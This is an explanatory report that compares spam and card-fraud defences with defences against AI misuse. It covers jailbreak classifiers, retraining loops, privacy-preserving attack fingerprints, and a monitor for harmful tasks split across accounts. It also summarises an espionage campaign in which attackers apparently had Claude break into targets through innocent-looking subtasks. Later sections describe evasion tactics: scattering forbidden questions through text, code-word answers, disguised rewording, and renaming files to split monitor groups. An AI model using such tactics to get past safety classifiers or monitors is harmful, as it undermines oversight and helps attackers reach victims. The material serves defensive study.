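In the condition, better filters lower p and blocklists lower n. A spammer can partly offset a lower p by sending more messages, but only while sending costs almost nothing.

In misuse campaigns against AI models, the identities are accounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an account costs $5 and survives 100 requests. Replacing accounts then adds 5 cents to each request. A distiller who values each answer at one cent would lose money and stop. But if someone values one particular answer at $1,000 and has a 1% chance of getting it with each request, a request is worth $10 to them on average, and doubling the price of accounts would hardly affect them. Defences that make identities expensive therefore work best against campaigns that need many successes that are each worth little, as most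 spam does.

### Cutting off the payments

The condition also depends on v, which falls to zero if the spammer cannot collect the money from a sale. In 2011 Levchenko and colleagues traced the whole business behind spam for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the payments. Most of the spammers were independent advertisers who worked on commission for an "affiliate programme", which ran the shop and dealt with the banks.

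Levchenko and colleagues looked for the scarcest resource in this chain.

| What the business needs | How concentrated it was | How hard it was to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One Russian registrar had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains | About 900 accredited registrars; under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | One Romanian provider hosted over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of providers and millions of infected computers; from $30 a month |
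| A bank to accept card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | Few willing banks; at least five days and often weeks |

A spammer who lost a registrar or a host could choose among hundreds of other registrars and thousands of other hosts, even though spammers' registrars, hosts and banks all look concentrated. Banks are harder to replace because many refuse risky customers, and those that accept them may keep back part of a merchant's revenue as security against refunds. The researchers kept placing orders over the next four months and found that many programmes still used the same bank. Most of those that had changed went to another bank on the original list, and three went to the only new bank that appeared.

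The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks. Defenders could use test purchases to identify a new bank faster than a merchant could find one. The researchers expected political difficulties, but issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in much the same way.

Something similar happened in 2011, when Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods. Brand owners could now buy from a suspect site and send the evidence to the card networks, which identified the merchant's bank and told it to act or face fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years to see how well this worked. Nearly every merchant account that drew a complaint fell out of use within 30 days. The researchers then ordered from the same programmes again and compared the results with those for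 accounts that had fallen out of use without a complaint.

| Next order | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No order succeeded again | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced programmes to change banks, and few programmes stopped altogether. Criminologists call this displacement, when crime moves to another route after one closes, and it also happens in card fraud. But changing banks cost far more than changing botnets. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and McCoy and colleagues thought that many programmes lost more than $1 million of this money when they were forced to leave.

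Sellers of counterfeit software suffered much more than sellers of medicines. From November 2011 a large software maker complained about all the programmes that sold copies of its products, and complained again whenever one found a new bank. For six of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, no later order succeeded, compared with four of the 32 pharmacy accounts. One programme told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new way to take payments, and a member of a Russian forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for such software. The complaints were not the only cause, because a Latvian bank that served several programmes also collapsed in November 2011 for unrelated reasons.

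The surviving merchants adapted in ways that hurt their own sales. To keep out investigators making test purchases, some phoned new customers or asked for a photo of their driving licence or a prescription. These checks also blocked real customers. After one programme began asking for identity documents, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other programmes dropped the products of the company that had complained about them, which removed its grounds for complaint. Two software sellers kept their banks this way.

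Some merchants lied to the banks instead. Merchants labelled almost 90% of pharmacy payments correctly in 2010, but by mid-2012 they disguised nearly 70% as groceries, cosmetics or something else. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Banks often closed such accounts as soon as they found out, without waiting for a brand owner to complain. Sellers also tried PayPal and Bitcoin but had little success, because most Western customers expected to pay by card.

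### Which gains lasted

The McColo shutdown gave users about four months of relief, and later shutdowns gave less. The campaign against counterfeit software did more lasting damage, but McCoy and colleagues followed it for only about eight months. They thought it worked because the software maker pursued every programme at once, and they found that closing accounts "here and there" raised operators' costs without persuading them to quit. A similar effort against misuse campaigns would probably need AI companies to share information, since an operator banned by one can move to another.

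Authentication also seems to have remained effective, because a mail provider can enforce it on every message, and a spammer who stops forging names has to build a reputation for new ones. Despite these measures, spam still made up almost half of email traffic in 2025, by Kaspersky's count, but little of it now reaches readers, and it costs spammers more to replace whatever defenders block.

Google (2015) described its earlier defences as an arms race in which criminals adapted or found systems that were still vulnerable. It therefore also began to attack the businesses that supported those criminals. By studying how criminals registered accounts in bulk, it made Google accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market, which raises R in the break-even condition by about a third. An increase of that size would drive out only attackers who were already close to losing money, but Kanich and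 colleagues' results suggest that many spammers were.

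## How is card fraud stopped, and where does it go next?

*Statistical Fraud Detection*, a review by Bolton and Hand (2002), separates prevention, which makes cards harder to copy or misuse, from detection, which looks for signs of fraud in payments. Card issuers rely on both. Detection has improved over the decades, but criminals have responded to each big step in prevention by moving towards payments it did not protect.

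### Scoring one payment

Suppose someone enters a card number in an online shop to buy headphones for £100. The card's issuer receives the amount, the time, the shop and often some details of the device. During authorisation, the issuer checks that the card is valid and that the customer has enough money or credit, and it scores the payment's risk by comparing it with the card's past use. If the result is doubtful, the issuer can challenge the customer, for example by asking for a code sent to their phone.

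A simple score can start from the base rate of fraud, such as 0.068% for remote card payments in Europe. The issuer then adjusts it for each clue, according to how much more common the clue is in fraudulent payments than in honest ones. The ratios here are invented.

| What the issuer sees | How many times more common in fraud |
|---|---|
| The amount is five times the card's usual | 4 |
| The device is new to this card | 6 |
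| This is the third purchase in ten minutes | 5 |
| The shop sells goods that are easy to resell | 3 |

Together the clues multiply the odds of fraud by 360, which raises the probability from 0.068% to about 20%. If the parcel is going to the cardholder's home, which is fifty times more common in honest payments than in fraudulent ones, the probability falls to about 0.5%.

Like Graham's spam filter, this calculation treats the clues as independent, but they often are not. A customer on holiday may pay in a new place, spend more than usual and visit unfamiliar shops, all for one innocent reason. A model that learns from past payments can account for clues that tend to occur together.

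The issuer's decision also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment costs the issuer the full £100 and declining an honest one costs £15 in lost business. A challenge costs £1 on average, because it annoys people and some give up. One fraudster in ten gets past it. The expected costs are as follows.

| Chance of fraud | Approve | Challenge | Decline |
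|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £0.10 | £1.01 | £14.99 |
| 20% | £20.00 | £3.00 | £12.00 |
| 90% | £90.00 | £10.00 | £1.50 |

With these costs, the issuer should approve payments with a risk below about 1%, decline those above 56% and challenge the rest.

### From rules to learned scores

Before banks scored transactions with models learned from data, they relied on fixed rules. Bolton and Hand describe patterns that such rules can check for. Many people spend so steadily that their cumulative spending is almost a straight line on a graph, so a sudden bend deserves attention. Some people keep one card for petrol and another for groceries, so an unusual purchase on either stands out. Other patterns are suspicious on any card, such as a burst of purchases of jewellery or small electrical goods. Banks need to detect fraud quickly because someone with a stolen card usually spends as much as possible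 before the bank blocks it.

By the mid-1990s researchers were training neural networks on past payments. A neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature and each combination of features. HNC Software sold a fraud detection package called Falcon that relied heavily on neural networks. The networks could be used alongside older checks. In one database that Bolton and Hand mention, a conventional system had cut the share of fraudulent payments from 0.2% to 0.1% before the researchers applied their network.

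When fraud is that rare, a program that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure for comparing systems. Bolton and Hand suggest fixing the number of cases that staff can investigate, then choosing the system that finds the most fraud among them. A bank that can review 500 payments a day needs a model that puts as many frauds as possible among its 500 highest scores, and the order of the rest hardly matters.

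Banks also use anomaly detection to catch new kinds of fraud. They have to keep their old detectors too, because there are always new criminals who don't know which methods have failed. An AI company would have the same reason to keep blocking jailbreaks that experienced attackers have abandoned.

Scoring is harder when the criminal opened the account, because there is no honest history to compare with. Bolton and Hand note that issuers can check the details on an application and then watch for warning signs, such as a first-time cardholder who immediately makes many purchases. But this kind of fraudster is in less of a hurry than a card thief and may go unnoticed until a repayment is due. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from British banks and card companies, criminals who applied for cards in other people's names stole £16.1 million in 2025, less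 than 3% of card fraud. AI companies may face a larger share of abuse from accounts that the abuser opened, because they often require far less proof of identity than banks do.

Current systems draw on much more information, such as the hundreds of attributes in Visa's score. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, also analyses how customers behave while using their accounts, which can reveal an impostor who has the right password. Outsiders can't easily tell how much better the newest models are, because banks avoid publishing details that would help criminals. The British industry reports that it stopped 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025.

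### Card testing

A criminal who buys or guesses card numbers does not know which ones work. To find out, the criminal can try each number in a small payment, which the cardholder is less likely to notice, and keep those the issuer approves. This is called card testing. In 2024, tricking the cardholder accounted for 2% of fraudulent remote card payments in Europe, and theft of card details for about 65%. The EBA and ECB suggest that mass card testing may help explain why the share involving trickery is so small.

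The basic defence is to limit attempts. A three-digit security code has 1,000 possible values, so someone who has every other card detail and gets five tries has a 0.5% chance of guessing it. But if each shop counts only its own declines, a hundred shops together allow 500 tries, and the chance rises to 50%. The issuer or the card network has to keep the count, because only they see the attempts at every shop.

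A limit on each card also misses a criminal who tries thousands of cards once each, so defenders also count attempts by shop, device and block of card numbers. If a small charity that normally receives 40 donations a day suddenly gets 3,000 donation attempts in an hour, mostly declined, criminals are probably using it to test cards, even if no card appears twice.

Criminals also adapt to any fixed limit they know about. Bolton and Hand give an example from money laundering. Since 1970, American law has required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so launderers began to divide larger sums into smaller deposits at different banks. A bank can detect this by adding up an account's deposits over a short period, such as a day, but it cannot see deposits at other banks.

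Issuers can also make declines less informative. Suppose a criminal lacks a card's expiry date and three-digit security code, and there are 60 possible expiry months. If each decline identified the wrong detail, the criminal could find the month and then the code in at most 1,060 tries. If declines don't show which detail was wrong, the criminal may need up to 60,000 tries. Honest customers who mistype a digit also don't learn what to correct, though the issuer can tell them privately through its app. An AI company cannot hide a refusal, but it can avoid saying which detector caused it.

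By comparing payments across shops, a card network can use a criminal's test payments to work out where the cards were copied. Suppose forty cards each make a £1 payment at the same flower shop within an hour. The florist sees forty small sales, but the card network can see that thirty-eight of the cards had paid at one petrol station in March, where somebody probably copied them. Issuers can then replace other cards that paid there, including ones the criminal has not tested yet. An AI company that compared its accounts could similarly detect a misuse campaign that tried out a jailbreak on cheap accounts.

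### Chip cards and the move online

The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data for every payment, so anyone who copies it can make a working card. A chip uses a secret key to compute a new code that the issuer can check for each payment. Britain introduced chip cards with PINs between 2003 and 2006, earlier than most countries. The British losses below come from The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005) for 2004, PYMNTS for 2008 and 2010, and UK Finance for later years.

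| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases (online, phone and mail) | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7m | £150.8m | £504m |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m | £610m |
| 2010 | £47.6m | £226.9m | £365.4m |
| 2018 | £16.3m | £506.4m | £671.4m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | £594.9m |

Counterfeiting in Britain rose after chip cards arrived and took five years to return to its earlier level. Anderson and Murdoch (2014) explain why in *EMV*, an article named after the chip card standard. Customers now typed their PINs in shops as well as at cash machines, and criminals tampered with shop terminals to record the PINs along with the card details. Most British chips also held a copy of the magnetic stripe's data, so the criminals could make stripe cards and withdraw cash with them. Much of the fraud also moved abroad to countries that had not yet adopted chips, where it nearly doubled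 in two years, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*.

Remote purchases made up 30% of card fraud losses in 2004, 54% in 2008 and 71% in 2025. Chips do almost nothing to protect these payments, because the customer only types in the card's details. Anderson and Murdoch conclude that criminals first responded to chip cards by moving online.

Online shopping was growing anyway, though, which accounts for some of the increase in remote fraud. When remote fraud rose by 24% in 2004, the British payments association APACS said it had grown in line with the number of businesses taking remote orders. When it rose by 29% in the year to the first half of 2005, APACS said chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2005). The two growth rates are close, so chip cards may have added only a little to a rise that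 was already under way.

Criminals also didn't fully replace their lost income with other fraud. Total fraud losses fell by 40% between 2008 and 2010, and remote fraud fell too. Losses later rose again, but people were also spending far more by card. Fraud fell from 0.14% of card spending in 2004 to 0.057% in 2025. At the 2004 rate, losses in 2025 would have been about £1.5 billion instead of £595 million. Chip cards explain only part of this decline, since detection was improving over the same period.

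The United States adopted chip cards about a decade later, with less success. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, debit card fraud rates on networks such as Visa and Mastercard rose both in person and online from 2015 to 2021. Displacement alone cannot explain this, because it would have reduced in-person fraud. Anderson and Murdoch had warned that American banks would not benefit for some time, because cards would keep their magnetic stripes until shops and cash machines had new equipment.

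In Britain, criminals moved to payments the chip did not cover. An AI company should expect misuse to move in a similar way if it closely monitors its chatbot but neglects the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the same model.

### Stronger checks and the turn to persuasion

European law has required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments since 2020. The customer must give two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from their phone. For remote payments, the approval is valid only for one amount and one recipient, so a criminal cannot reuse it for a different purchase.

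Strong authentication seems to reduce card fraud. In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area were twice as likely to be fraudulent without it, according to the EBA and ECB. When the shop's bank was outside the area, where the law may not require the check, the fraud rate by value was 17 times the rate for domestic payments. These comparisons are imperfect because payments abroad differ from domestic ones in other ways. Credit transfers, in which customers send money directly from their bank accounts, had more fraud when they used strong authentication. The EBA and ECB attribute this to banks using the check mostly for larger and riskier transfers.

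Criminals can also get past the check by persuading the customer to complete it. Fraudulent credit transfers in the area rose by 24% to €2.5 billion in 2024, while card fraud rose by only 4%. Trickery's share of the value of fraudulent transfers rose from 65% in 2023 to 74% in 2024, which implies that losses to trickery rose from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion and that other fraudulent transfers fell slightly. The average fraudulent transfer was worth €2,155, many times more than the average fraudulent card payment, so a criminal can spend much longer on each victim and still profit.

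British criminals also trick people into revealing one-time passcodes, which they use to make a purchase or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on their own phone. UK Finance says that such checks have reduced the amount criminals take each time, and the average loss on a fraudulent remote purchase fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. Over the same period, cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses barely changed. Criminals responded to the smaller takings by committing more frauds, as spammers sent more mail when filters blocked more of it.

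Displacement has also occurred among scams in which people send money themselves. In some, a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, for example by posing as a solicitor and sending new bank details to a house buyer. Banks can catch many of these payments by checking that the recipient's name matches the account. Diverted payments made up more than half of losses from all scams of this kind in 2020 but under a quarter in 2025. In other scams, the victim pays the person they intended to pay, such as the seller of a fake investment, so a name check doesn't help. Losses from these rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Some of the increase reflects older crimes, because victims can take years to realise that an investment was fake. The totals also don't distinguish criminals who changed methods from new ones.

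### Who pays for fraud

The earlier table assumed that the issuer bore the whole loss from a fraudulent payment. An issuer that bore none of it would have little reason to pay for a challenge. Liability rules, which determine who must pay when fraud succeeds, therefore affect how much each party invests in stopping it.

Banks in Europe and Canada got shops to accept chip cards by changing their contracts so that the shop paid for any disputed purchase made without a PIN. A shop could avoid these losses by buying a new terminal, so the rule put the cost on somebody who could prevent the fraud. Anderson and Murdoch expected a similar change to be harder in the United States, where retailers had more political power. But in October 2015 the American card networks began making shops without chip readers pay for much counterfeit fraud.

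British banks also shifted liability onto cardholders. When a criminal had used the correct PIN, banks tended to argue that the cardholder must have been careless or complicit, and the cardholder could hardly prove otherwise. Anderson and Murdoch describe a man whose card was stolen in Turkey and whose bank refused a refund because the shop had reported that a PIN was used. He obtained the receipt and found that the thief had signed for the goods. Thieves could also use a known method to pay with a stolen chip card without its PIN. Banks could often detect this by comparing the card's record of the payment with the terminal's, but only one British bank appeared to be trying. Anderson and Murdoch argue that many failures in Europe came from passing losses to merchants and cardholders who could not defend themselves.

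Liability may also explain why remote fraud went unchecked for so long. Britain spent £1–2 billion on chip and PIN, mainly to stop losses that fell on a few large banks. Remote fraud was by then the larger problem but received much less investment, perhaps because its cost was spread over many merchants, according to *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

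American debit cards show how much these incentives can change. Fraud losses on cards from the larger banks rose from $7.80 per $10,000 spent in 2011 to $17.63 in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. Mass Market Retailers, a trade magazine, reports the shares that banks and merchants paid in each year. Applying those shares to the Federal Reserve's figures, and assuming that cardholders paid the rest, gives the approximate cost to each group.

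| Who bore the loss | Per $10,000 spent in 2011 | Per $10,000 spent in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | $4.66 | $4.99 |
| Merchants | $2.99 | $8.80 |
| Cardholders | $0.15 | $3.84 |

Fraud more than doubled, but the banks' own losses hardly changed. Part of the shift probably comes from the growth of online payments, where merchants usually bear the loss. In the earlier example, a bank that bore 28% of each fraud loss, as American banks did in 2023, would save money by raising its threshold for challenging a payment from a 1% risk of fraud to about 4%. It would then let through many frauds that a challenge would have stopped.

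European rules let a payment provider with a low fraud rate skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to €500 that it judges to be low-risk, but the provider is then liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised. About 29% of the remote card payments made without strong authentication in 2024 used this exemption. Fraud made up 0.08–0.09% of their value, about the same as for remote card payments in general, so providers seem to have chosen reasonably safe payments to exempt.

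Customers who are tricked into transferring money have had less protection, and in 2024 they bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in Europe. Britain has required payment firms to refund most such victims since October 2024, up to £85,000 each. In 2025 firms returned £354.3 million, or 61% of what victims lost, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Total losses still rose 19% that year. Refunds do not deter criminals directly, and it is too early to tell whether the cost will lead banks to stop more payments.

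UK Finance argues that technology and telephone companies should also pay, because 66% of these scams begin online and another 17% begin by phone or text. It represents the banks, which would benefit from sharing the bill, but its argument fits the history of chip cards, since online platforms can remove fake adverts that banks never see. An AI company is in much the same position as those platforms when somebody uses its model to defraud or attack others, because most of the loss falls on the victims. The company itself bears the loss when somebody illicitly distils its model. Unless the law or public pressure changes this, AI companies will therefore have a stronger financial reason to detect the copying of their models than to detect many uses that harm other people.

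## Can known jailbreaks be blocked the way known spam is?

Shared jailbreaks are copies, like most spam, so a provider could store the known ones and block repeats, as Brightmail did with spam. But people can reword a jailbreak as easily as a spammer can reword an advertisement. The defences AI companies have described are therefore mostly statistical detectors, which they retrain when a new jailbreak appears.

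### Screening requests and answers

Anthropic guards Claude with classifiers, separate models that check its traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. An input classifier checks each request, and an output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, rather than from examples of attacks. It permits explaining school chemistry, for instance, but not producing restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers then had these translated, paraphrased and combined with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers were trained on each forbidden subject in many forms.

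The researchers tested the classifiers on jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons questions. The classifiers cut the share that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to less than 5%. The 86% overstates how often a typical jailbreak worked, because the researchers had discarded attempts that failed even on a model without safety training. The classifiers made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the computing required by 23.7%.

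Anthropic tested an earlier prototype against human attackers, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly every question in a subject. The researchers estimated that testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

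None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks. The testers who did best reworded the questions to sound innocent, or obtained very long answers that happened to score points. The classifiers thus made old attacks useless, as a signature detector would, but without storing a copy of each one. They did not stop every new attack. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bounty programme participant found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

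Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through harmless-looking text, or get the model to answer in code words that the output classifier could not interpret without the question. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but used 50% more compute than the first generation.

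The final system saves compute by checking traffic in stages. The first check is a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the numbers the model computes internally while it writes an answer. Since the model computes these anyway, the probe adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, and staged checks need that independence.

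The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
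| The same in two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clear, as Anthropic puts the final system's cost at about 1% of the cost of running the model. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on only a few successful jailbreaks. Even if the final system were no more robust than the two-stage system without a probe, testers would have found at most one serious jailbreak about half the time.

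The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the starting point. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop from the first-generation system in the table is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more often than the two before it.

If ten requests in a million were real jailbreak attempts and the system caught them all, only 2% of its refusals would be correct, even if it refused just 0.05% of requests. That may be tolerable when a wrong refusal means only one missing answer.

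None of these systems is unbreakable. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody had found one for the final system after about 1,700 hours of testing.

Disguises also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two jailbreaks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Spammers faced a similar trade-off, since bland wording got past filters but sold less. But the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers can find disguises that do less damage.

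### From a few examples to a retrained classifier

When an attacker finds a new jailbreak, the provider has to respond before many people copy it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples a provider would need to do this. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak techniques and had a language model write up to 1,000 variations of each, aimed at different harmful requests. They then retrained a classifier on these variations and on harmless requests.

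The retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same techniques by 99.6%, and that of modified versions it had not seen by 93.6%. When the researchers retrained on the examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the variations of them.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to block, much like the handwritten rules in early spam filters. The patterns worked well against the techniques they were written for but lost much more of their effect when the attacker modified those techniques.

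The experiment used published techniques and 2024 models, and it assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Later systems apply the idea through regular updates. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) comes closest to a feed of spam signatures. On a schedule its operator chooses, such as weekly, it collects known jailbreaks from public datasets and summarises newly published attack methods.

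*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for requests unlike those it was trained on and learns from them. It needed a median of two small updates to reach its best performance against a new kind of attack, but it learns nothing from harmful requests that look ordinary.

The security company Sangfor has used a fuller version of the loop in its commercial product since April 2026. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how it handles a new jailbreak technique:

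1. Sangfor's staff learn of the technique from customers, their own tests, research papers or security forums. They confirm it and collect at least 30 examples.
2. A language model works out the rules of the disguise, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese. It applies them to stored requests, about half of them harmless, and produces about 4,000 new examples.
3. The system checks the examples and keeps all those that the current detector gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones.
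4. It trains a new detector on these and all earlier examples, and releases it only if it does well on the new threat without getting much worse on old ones.

One round takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90, and includes about two hours of human work. In two months the loop dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, missing only an attack in a language that the models writing the examples handled badly. The loop is still about a hundred times slower than Brightmail, which sent out new spam fingerprints every five or ten minutes, but each of the loop's updates also covers variations that nobody has sent yet.

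The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. Before the detector was updated to catch jailbreaks framed as role play, it flagged 67% of the harmless requests in that test. Afterwards it flagged 1.7%, because it had learned that role play alone is not a sign of misuse.

The results also show how much the detector depends on being trained on each trick. Ming and colleagues measured it with an F1 score, which is out of 100 and falls when a detector misses attacks or flags innocent requests. On requests disguised in mathematical notation, the score started at 58 and reached only 69 after five rounds of training on other threats. One round of training on that disguise raised it to 97. A statistical detector that a company updates this way behaves partly like a signature detector with very broad signatures.

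The 16 to 24 hours start when staff confirm a threat, which attackers may already have been using for some time. The loop also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not cover jailbreaks that build up over a long conversation. Sangfor kept the human check even though it slows the loop, because the check makes it harder for attackers to poison the training data the way Nelson and colleagues did with spam.

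### Do attackers reuse jailbreaks?

Fast updates are worthwhile only if attackers reuse the same jailbreak, or a close variant, many times. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found evidence of such reuse by accident. They had built a monitor that compares requests from different accounts to detect split tasks, and asked six testers to attack it for two months. The testers made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs.

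Some testers tried ordinary jailbreaks instead, such as presenting an attack as routine code review. The monitor caught many of these too, because testers reused variations of a jailbreak under new user IDs. As similar activity built up in other sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag the next attempt. Extra text within one conversation improved detection only up to a few thousand tokens.

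The testers could see how suspicious the monitor rated each request and which requests it had grouped together. They could have learned from this that repetition gave them away, but they still repeated themselves. Less informed attackers would probably do the same.

However, six people who attack the same few targets for two months will almost inevitably repeat themselves, so the exercise cannot show how often real attackers do. It also gives no information about someone who succeeds on the first attempt and leaves. Testers could also delay detection by changing file names and vocabulary, which made the monitor put related requests into different groups. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to compare each request with several nearby groups.

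### Sharing fingerprints of known attacks

Brightmail's customers benefited from spam other people received. This kind of sharing is harder for AI services, because a prompt can contain private information, and even services within one company may not be allowed to exchange prompts. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends reworded versions of one malicious instruction to a company's programming, customer support and data analysis tools. If a different team runs each tool, nobody sees the pattern.

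Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, propose a fingerprint that Microsoft's services, for example, could exchange without revealing the prompt. When one service flags a prompt, software on that service does the following:

1. It replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with general labels.
2. It uses a language model to turn the text into a long list of numbers, 768 in one version, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
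3. It reduces each number to one bit, which is 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. The list 0.4, −0.2, 0.7, −0.1 becomes 1010.
4. It flips some bits at random, so that nobody can be sure what any original bit was.

The chance of keeping a bit unchanged is

p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

where α sets the balance between privacy and accuracy. At α = 2, the setting in the main tests, p is about 0.88, so the software flips about 92 of the 768 bits. Another service can then count how many bits differ between this fingerprint and those of its own past prompts. Two unrelated fingerprints differ in about 384 places on average, and a much smaller difference suggests the same attack.

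Unlike early spam fingerprints, BinaryShield can still match a prompt after small changes to the text. Gill and colleagues compared it with SimHash, an older fingerprint that depends on the wording. Both matched nearly all attacks in which a few words had changed. When a language model paraphrased the whole prompt, BinaryShield's F1 score was 0.94 out of 1 and SimHash's was 0.77. In Hall's formula for spam, a hundred paraphrases might then count as only a few versions, so defenders would need far fewer reports.

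Matching paraphrases makes false matches more likely. In a test where half the pairs were real matches, 92% of the matches BinaryShield found among paraphrased prompts were correct. These figures imply that about 8% of unrelated pairs also matched. At the same setting, a search through 100,000 unrelated prompts could return about 8,000 false matches. By Brightmail's own figures, its fingerprints of copied spam were far more precise.

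BinaryShield is more useful for ranking possible matches. Gill and colleagues hid paraphrased attacks among 100,000 entries, mostly ordinary conversations, and searched for each one. The right entry came first 79% of the time and was among the first five 93% of the time. Without the privacy steps, the figures were 85% and 97%. An analyst can easily check five candidates, so a company could use the method to find out whether an attack on one service had also reached another. Automatic blocking would need a much stricter setting, which would miss more paraphrases.

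Gill and colleagues tested only English prompts, and the paraphrases all came from one model. They also did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint, which companies would want to know before sharing fingerprints with competitors.

### What blocking copies costs an attacker

The break-even condition for spam also applies here, with the jailbreak in place of the account. R is now the cost of finding a jailbreak, and n is the number of times people can use it before the provider blocks it. The one serious jailbreak against Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find. If a skilled attacker's time is worth $100 an hour, an invented figure, finding it cost $3,000. That is $1 per use if the jailbreak works 3,000 times, but $100 per use if the provider blocks it after 30, and anyone selling cheap access to forbidden answers would lose money at that rate.

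Someone who needs a single answer pays $3,000 whether or not the provider blocks copies of the jailbreak afterwards. A private jailbreak used once gives the provider no second copy to match and only one example, far fewer than the 30 that Sangfor's loop requires.

Many dangerous projects require more than one answer. Sharma and colleagues roughly estimated that an attacker would have about a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step project. They assumed that the steps were independent and that the attacker had a 60% chance at each one, which was their best tester's success rate. Attackers can improve their chances by trying other jailbreaks at the steps that fail, but each further attempt gives the provider another example to learn from.

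Peng and colleagues accept that fast updates may be inadequate when a single answer can directly cause great harm. In that case the provider has to stop the jailbreak on its first use, with classifiers that were not trained on it.

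## Can a monitor catch a harmful task split across many accounts?

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its tool for having Claude do programming work with little supervision. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that a group Anthropic confidently links to the Chinese state had picked about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial firms and government agencies. The group had Claude try to break into them through small tasks that each looked innocent, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

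Claude did 80–90% of the work, and Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at four to six points in each campaign. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, and this sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. Brown and colleagues point out in the paper on their monitor that Anthropic had to piece the evidence together from separate sessions.

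Card issuers also look for sudden bursts of activity, but usually before the next payment goes through. In this attack, some break-ins had already succeeded before the burst was detected. Speed may also become a weaker clue, because many honest customers now run agents, models that work through long tasks in many steps and can send requests just as fast. After the attack, Anthropic said it was prototyping systems to detect such operations earlier.

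### Why one conversation is not enough

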